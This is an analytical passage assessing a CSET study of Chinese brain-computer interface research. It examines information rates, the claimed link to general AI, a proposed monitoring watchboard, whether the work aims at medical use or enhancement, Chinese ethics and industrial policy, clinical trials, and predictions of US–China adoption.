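For a hybrid to outperform a person at a keyboard, information would have to pass between brain and machine faster than it does through speech or the hands. Researchers measure the rate in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. An endnote in the 2024 study gives the rate of human speech as 39 bits a second, or 2,340 a minute. In the main text, Riesenhuber says that conventional EEG methods extract a few bits, or perhaps tens of bits, per minute. He says newer methods using machine learning have raised the rate at least tenfold, and cites a 2019 paper by Nagel and Spüler as an example.

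On these figures, conventional EEG transmits information at less than a twentieth of the rate of speech, and it would still be slower after a tenfold improvement. Chinese results also put scalp systems well below speech. The 2020 survey cites a review by Zhang Dan and colleagues, which reported that a scalp system from the Chinese Academy of Sciences reached 6.3 bits a second in 2017, then the fastest on record. That is 378 bits a minute, or about 16% of the rate of speech.

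Tianjin University's 216-key speller of 2023 took 1.2 seconds per selection. If all keys are equally likely, each correct choice carries $\log_2 216 \approx 7.75$ bits, so the speller could transmit at most about 6.5 bits a second, or 388 a minute. (The estimate is this reference's own, and mistakes would lower the rate.) The speller's rate is nearly the same as that of the system from six years earlier, though the two had different designs and Tianjin was trying to increase the number of commands as well as the speed. A healthy user could have said the same thing aloud about six times faster.

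Implants are the more serious candidates. Riesenhuber expects them eventually to exceed the data rates that people achieve with their hands. But the amount of data an implant records is a poor guide to how much its user can communicate. The 2020 survey describes a portable system by Liu Zhaoxu and colleagues that takes up to 20,000 samples a second from a single channel, at 16 bits each. This comes to 320,000 bits a second, more than 8,000 times the rate of speech, but most of the data is noise or activity unrelated to the message. The rate of communication depends on how much of the user's intention software can recover, and may also be limited by how fast people form intentions. If people speak at 39 bits a second because that is how fast they can put thoughts together, a better implant would help those who cannot speak far more than those who can.

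Sending information into the brain is harder still. To read a person's choice of letter, software only has to tell a few patterns of brain activity apart. To deliver a fact or the result of a calculation, a device would have to create the right activity in the right neurons, which makes the obstacles listed in the 2020 survey even more serious.

Even if engineers solved the technical problems with brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), the result would be a person who could use a computer very quickly, and it would still be unproven that this leads to general AI. The 2024 study counts and classifies BCI research, which can show that Chinese scientists are trying to build better links between brains and computers. It includes no experiment or model that tests whether a faster link produces a more general intelligence.

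In July 2025 Hannas told The Washington Times that developers would not get human-equivalent AI "just by increasing the parameters", the adjustable numbers inside a model. He said they would have to add modules and sooner or later give the AI a body. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of the tasks AI models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, was doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of METR's tasks involve software. That length was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. These results weaken the case for BCIs as a necessary route, since the models gained their abilities without any connection to a brain. They do not refute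 Hannas, whose remark was about size alone and about matching people in every respect.

### The risks and the proposed watchboard

Hannas and colleagues name three risks from Chinese BCI research outside medicine. In the medium term, closer links between people and computers could make China's workers more productive and its armed forces more effective. In the longer term, combined human and machine systems could become generally intelligent. The authors also worry about ethics and privacy if China uses BCI devices widely at home or exports them. Only the second risk depends on the disputed step to general AI. For example, a headband that sends an employer data on a worker's attention uses existing technology and raises privacy questions. The authors expect practical uses well before any contribution to general AI.

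The authors argue that all three risks are greater because Chinese scientists are under more pressure than foreign ones to do what their government sponsors expect. Their evidence is thin. They cite a personal communication from John Chen, one of the study's outside reviewers, and note that most of the papers acknowledge government funding. Public money pays for much university research in other countries too, so the funding alone does not show unusual pressure.

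The authors recommend monitoring Chinese science through public sources. In 2020 they called for a central US government body to do this, possibly outside the intelligence agencies, which in their view depend too much on secret information to notice scientific trends. The 2022 report described a pilot "watchboard", a system to alert analysts to signs of progress towards general AI. It centred on a database of Chinese researchers, organisations and their connections. The team planned to search the database, scientific literature, news and websites regularly for 100 to 200 terms in Chinese and English, including "brain-computer chip" and "cognitive enhancement", and analysts would then judge which matches mattered.

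CSET gave several reasons for building a system to monitor AI development in China. It wanted early warning, but also wanted to prevent overreaction, citing the supposed "missile gap" with the Soviet Union in the 1950s and 1960s. Better information could also reveal chances to work with China on safety. The authors tested their methods on two cases, neither of which concerned BCIs. At Xiamen University, they found signs that research on general AI had resumed. In Wuhan, they had missed the growth of a major AI centre until it was hard to overlook, a failure they said proper monitoring might have prevented.

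A working monitoring system would have needed about eleven staff, most of them Chinese linguists. The authors offered to share their methods with any non-commercial American or allied organisation willing to run it, but none had set up such a system by March 2024. The 2024 study repeated the offer and called for a global consortium to do the monitoring. According to an endnote, broader projects were under discussion with American and British policymakers.

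## How far Chinese research is aimed at enhancement rather than medicine

In its one-page summary of the study, CSET accepts that much Chinese BCI work addresses disorders of the nervous system, but adds that researchers and their funders "also see cognitive augmentation as a primary goal". Chinese official texts and several leading Chinese researchers instead describe the main task as restoring functions that patients have lost, and improving the abilities of healthy people as a secondary aim at an early stage.

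According to CSET, WIRED magazine cited the study in an article about a Chinese company that, at a forum in Beijing, had shown a monkey moving a robotic arm by thought. Hannas told the magazine that the Chinese were "strongly motivated" and that their work was at least as advanced as anyone else's. In CSET's account of the article, Americans have tested similar systems for medical purposes, while Chinese progress extends to cognitive enhancement. The monkey demonstration is not evidence of that difference, because a paralysed person needs the same ability.

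### What the papers reveal about aims

The papers and patents in Hannas and colleagues' study are mainly evidence that Chinese laboratories can build something useful to healthy people, which does not show that they want to. The evidence of intent comes from statements by scientists and companies about merging people with machines. The study concludes only that the published research is "consistent with" what Chinese scientists say they want. The research is also consistent with a field aimed mainly at treating patients, because the reviewers accepted papers with only a "potential" use in enhancement.

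Spellers, wheelchairs and exoskeletons are hard to classify as either enhancement or medicine. The reviewers' "communication" label covers systems that let people communicate without voluntary muscle movement, which is what a patient with locked-in syndrome needs. A note to Riesenhuber's assessment excludes patients' use of spellers and brain-controlled wheelchairs as beyond the study's scope. The study therefore keeps these papers in its corpus but does not discuss their most obvious use.

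The CSET study argues that enhancement grows out of medical technology. This is a good reason to keep medical papers when forecasting what laboratories will be able to do, because a flexible electrode that records safely from a patient for ten years would be just as important to anyone who hoped to implant healthy people. But it does not make a paper on wheelchairs evidence that its researchers are aiming at enhancement.

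Both reviewers accepted only about one in 15 of the papers from the first keyword search, even though potential non-therapeutic uses counted. This low share suggests that enhancement is not a primary goal across the field, though that interpretation is this reference's own. The share does not measure how much Chinese work is medical, because a paper could be excluded for other reasons, such as mentioning BCIs only in passing or being accepted by just one reviewer. The later rounds started from known authors, so they are even weaker evidence of the balance between enhancement and medicine in the field.

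Some of the documents describe technology intended for healthy users. A system that brakes a car when the driver intends to stop, for example, is not mainly for hospital use. Riesenhuber also found patents on piano training, meditation training, preventing carsickness and measuring personality traits. But many non-medical devices only monitor people. An alarm that detects a tired driver does not improve the driver's mind, and a personality test is mostly useful to whoever orders it. Hannas and colleagues use "non-therapeutic" and "cognitive enhancement" almost interchangeably. They have good evidence that Chinese laboratories are working on non-medical devices, but weaker evidence that the laboratories want to raise human cognition.

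The companies in the study are similarly mixed. Stairmed, a Shanghai implant company, names "function enhancement" as an aim alongside restoring lost functions. The Tianqiao and Chrissy Chen Institute intends to extend its implants from therapy to cognitive augmentation. Zhiran Medical in Beijing, by contrast, offers "precise diagnosis and treatment of neurological diseases". BrainCo sells artificial limbs and a headband that monitors attention, which it introduced in a primary school in Zhejiang. Wang notes that Chinese schools stopped trials of such headbands after a media backlash. The study also quotes a 2023 industry survey by the technology news site 36Kr, which found that BCI companies saw supplying scientific tools to research laboratories as their main market outside medicine. Such sales, for example of EEG caps to psychology departments, are non-medical but have little to do with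 enhancement.

The study provides weaker support for CSET's claim about funders. The government bodies that the papers acknowledge, such as the National Natural Science Foundation, fund many kinds of science. An acknowledgement identifies the funder but not the reason for the grant, and Hannas and colleagues do not quote any grant's terms.

*Neurotechnology and international security*, an article by Kosal and Putney of the Georgia Institute of Technology first published in 2022, provides better evidence. They describe the China Brain Project, a national programme that began in 2016, as "one body, two wings". The body is basic research on how the brain works. One wing is the treatment of brain disorders and the other is "brain-machine intelligence", with equal emphasis on each. This comes close to CSET's "primary goal", at least for one large funder, although brain-machine intelligence includes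 machines that imitate the brain as well as BCIs. The American counterpart, the BRAIN Initiative, has no wing for brain-machine intelligence, and its stated goals are to understand the brain and treat its disorders.

### The 2024 ethics guidelines

Hannas and colleagues end their argument about intent with the ethics guidelines of February 2024, which they say "unambiguously" stated cognitive enhancement as a goal. They cite one passage that lists augmentative BCI research among five types of research and another that defines the term. These passages show that the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission recognises this kind of research and expects it to continue, but they do not make it a goal.

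Other passages would have supported the study's argument better. According to the commission, the fundamental purpose of BCI research is to "assist, enhance, and repair" the body's sensory and motor functions, or to improve the way people interact with computers. The commission also writes that researchers should explore non-medical uses "to a certain extent". Its examples are exoskeletons and the regulation of sleep, attention and memory, the last two of which are cognitive functions. Official China therefore does not regard BCIs as a purely medical technology.

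But the commission allows this exploration only under strict regulation and where there is a clear benefit. It tells researchers to focus mainly on restorative BCIs and to emphasise the public's health needs. It also asks them to develop augmentative BCIs in moderation and not to rush into applications before they have dealt with the risks. It says the technology is at an early stage and that nobody yet knows how much enhancement is appropriate or what the long-term effects would be. It wants strict rules for schools, workplaces and other competitive settings so that users do not gain an unfair advantage.

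The guidelines fit especially badly with the idea of merging people with machines. They describe augmentative BCIs as non-invasive, and discuss implants and devices threaded through blood vessels only as treatments for patients. They do not expressly forbid putting an implant in a healthy person, but none of their five types of research covers it. The commission also tells researchers to avoid work that "significantly interferes with or blurs human autonomy and self-awareness". It adds that augmentative BCIs should not replace or weaken human decision-making until they have proved better than humans and society has agreed to it.

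The guidelines are non-binding, so laboratories can ignore them. They also come from an ethics committee, whose job is to urge caution, and other parts of the government may be keener on enhancement. The document is therefore limited evidence of Chinese intentions in either direction. It supports the study's thesis by showing that the state accepts cognitive enhancement as a legitimate secondary aim, under conditions, but "unambiguously" is too strong.

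### Industrial policy since the study

The government's economic ambitions are clearer in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Implementation Opinions on Promoting the Innovative Development of the Brain-Computer Interface Industry* (2025). The ministry issued the policy with six other bodies, including the health and education authorities, the medical regulator and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. By 2027 they want internationally advanced Chinese electrodes, chips and complete devices, and faster adoption of BCIs in manufacturing, medicine and consumer goods. By 2030 they want two or three Chinese companies with global influence.

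CSET's translators note that the policy encourages uses in medical treatment, wearable displays and surveillance. Two of those three areas lie outside medicine, so "medicine first" does not accurately describe industrial policy. The ministries also describe BCIs as a way for biological and machine intelligence to work together, which recalls the "hybrid" intelligence of the 2017 AI plan. But the targets concern sales and technical performance, and a factory could meet its part by giving crane operators a helmet that detects fatigue. The policy strongly suggests that the state wants a large non-medical industry, but it is weaker evidence that the state wants to make people smarter.

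Support for BCIs in China has continued to grow. Xinhua's *BCI technology gathers pace in China, creating new health, well-being possibilities* (2026) reports that the government named BCIs a "future industry" in 2026 and included them in its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. Chinese BCI companies raised more money in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025.

### Trials and implants

Most of the figures on actual use come from medicine. *Clinical Translation of Brain-Computer Interface in China* (Chen, Qing and colleagues, 2026) counts 134 trials in the national clinical trial registry by the end of June 2026. Researchers registered five of them before 2020 and 40 in the first half of 2026. About 79% used non-invasive devices, and 65% concerned stroke. The paper also reports 26 studies that hospitals or researchers started on their own initiative, and five approved products. Three of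 the products are EEG systems for rehabilitation, and the other two are the NEO implant and a deep brain stimulator that also records brain activity.

These numbers don't measure how much enhancement work there is, because Chen and colleagues excluded studies of healthy participants. A company that sells a meditation headband would also have little reason to register a clinical trial. Approvals don't measure it either, because in June 2026 the medical regulator defined a BCI medical device as one intended to improve, restore, compensate for or replace impaired functions of the brain or spinal cord, which leaves out entertainment products.

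The registry is incomplete even for medicine. Chen and colleagues found no registered trials of "semi-invasive" implants, whose electrodes sit inside the skull without penetrating the brain. NEO is one such implant, and its makers tested it on 32 patients at 11 hospitals before its approval in March 2026. So the figures are evidence of a large and fast-growing medical effort, but they don't measure its share of all Chinese BCI work.

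NEO came from Tsinghua University, a leading university in the study's corpus on enhancement, and Neuracle, a company founded by a team from one of Tsinghua's laboratories. The approval covers people with spinal cord injuries in the neck, who wear a powered glove that the implant controls. This medical use doesn't show whether the research is ultimately aimed at medicine or enhancement, because a company that hoped to implant healthy people one day would also start with patients. Only patients stand to gain enough to justify brain surgery.

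Beinao-1, an implant from the Chinese Institute for Brain Research in Beijing and the company Xinzhida (also known as NeuCyber), is also intended for patients, in this case people paralysed by strokes or spinal injuries. The Beijing city government set up Xinzhida, according to the Jamestown Foundation, and in 2024 Hannas and colleagues thought the company looked like a broker for technology transfer. By October 2026 more than 44 people had received the implant, and one had had it for over 20 months, according to China Economic Net's *China's Brain-Computer Interface Ambitions Meet the Test of Reality* (2026). The team plans to apply for approval in 2027.

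Minmin Luo, who directs the institute, questioned the purpose of such devices at a conference in Beijing in November 2026, saying, "Now that we can do it, the question is: so what?" He argued that people with severe paralysis may care less about moving a cursor than about standing up or regaining control of basic bodily functions. He also said that companies must show their implants can do things that voice commands and eye trackers cannot. Luo was talking about patients, but by this standard implants would be much harder to justify for healthy people, because they can also use their hands.

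### Devices for healthy people

Devices worn on the head are a better test of the two readings because companies can already sell them to anyone. Luo thinks non-invasive BCIs could be used for monitoring. In a report released at the same conference, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the national BCI industry alliance concluded that non-medical applications were at an early stage. But much of the medical sector was also in research, trials or regulatory review, so non-medical applications were not as far behind as that conclusion suggests.

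According to the report, China's three main urban regions had 390 BCI companies, 77.4% of the national total. That implies about 500 companies nationwide. The same two organisations had counted more than 100 in 2023, although they may have changed their definition since. China Economic Net does not report how many of the companies work outside medicine. The organisers presented 15 products at the conference, including systems for monitoring emotions as well as implanted stimulators and recording chips.

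Tianjin University has the most papers in the corpus. Xinhua reported in July 2026 that the university's Haihe Laboratory and the companies the laboratory had launched were moving beyond restoring lost functions and into general well-being. One of these companies makes a system for stroke patients in which electrodes on the forearm move the fingers while the patient imagines closing a hand. The laboratory also uses brain signals to assess whether deaf children with cochlear implants understand what they hear. Another Tianjin company has developed a headband for everyday life that tracks sleep, plays calming music and applies electrical stimulation to the head.

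The ethics commission lists sleep regulation among the non-medical uses of augmentative BCIs, so the headband arguably belongs in that category, although its intended users have trouble sleeping. It falls far short of the blend of human and computer that Ming Dong, who runs the laboratory, called inevitable. Ni Guangjian, the laboratory's executive deputy director, told Xinhua that people should see the technology as a tool for real problems and not as "science fiction or a gimmick". Hannas and colleagues correctly expected laboratories to take methods from medicine to a wider public, but the applications that have reached that public so far are mostly for monitoring and relaxation.

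### Will China adopt BCIs first?

A country can widely adopt a technology that its laboratories developed for patients. Kosal and Putney tried to predict whether the United States or China would be first to adopt BCIs widely in commerce and the military. They compared the countries on a set of indicators and found that the indicators fell into two groups.

The United States led on research capacity. It planned to spend $6 billion on the BRAIN Initiative, against about $1 billion for the China Brain Project, and it had a stronger system for turning basic research into new technology. North America also had about 40% of the world market in 2019. China had political and social advantages. Its government can pursue the same goals for decades and order the use of a technology, and the aims of its brain project match those of its armed forces. Kosal and Putney also expected Chinese people to object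 less to devices that collect personal data. China also had more monkeys for the animal tests that implants need before human trials, with about 300,000 research monkeys in breeding colonies, compared with 30,000 to 40,000 in the United States.

To decide which group of indicators mattered more, Kosal and Putney looked at where people were already using BCIs. Schools in both countries had tried headsets that measure attention. But the only media reports of companies requiring workers to wear them were about companies in China, including state-owned firms that run power plants and trains and wanted to know whether staff were alert. Kosal and Putney concluded that China was more likely to adopt BCIs first, both commercially and in the military.

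The commercial half of this prediction is plausible, but it depends heavily on a few press reports. Comparing only two countries also cannot show which of China's advantages caused the difference between them. The cultural argument is indirect because it relies on national scores from surveys of IBM employees and other groups, and on research into attitudes to mobile phones and big data. Kosal and Putney warn that information about Chinese research is limited and that more information could change their conclusions.

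The study's case for military use is weaker, because none of its examples of current use is military. The researchers infer military use from China's close ties between civilian and military research, and from a US Army-funded report that expects commercial use to come first and make military use easier. They also cite a senior official in Chinese military science who called human-machine hybrid intelligence "the highest form of future intelligence", which is a clear statement of intent but not evidence of adoption. The introduction to *Warfare at the speed of thought* (Gielas, 2025), an August post on an International Committee of the Red Cross blog, stated that China and the United States were both field-testing BCIs, but this does not show which country is ahead.

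Kosal's article came out before the CSET study and uses different evidence, so its argument does not depend on the study's. But her prediction is not an entirely independent check, because she was one of the study's three outside reviewers, and Hannas and colleagues cite her article when they explain why they leave military uses to other specialists. Her prediction also concerns the adoption of BCIs outside medicine, which need not involve enhancing intelligence. For example, an employer can make train drivers wear EEG caps without making them more intelligent.
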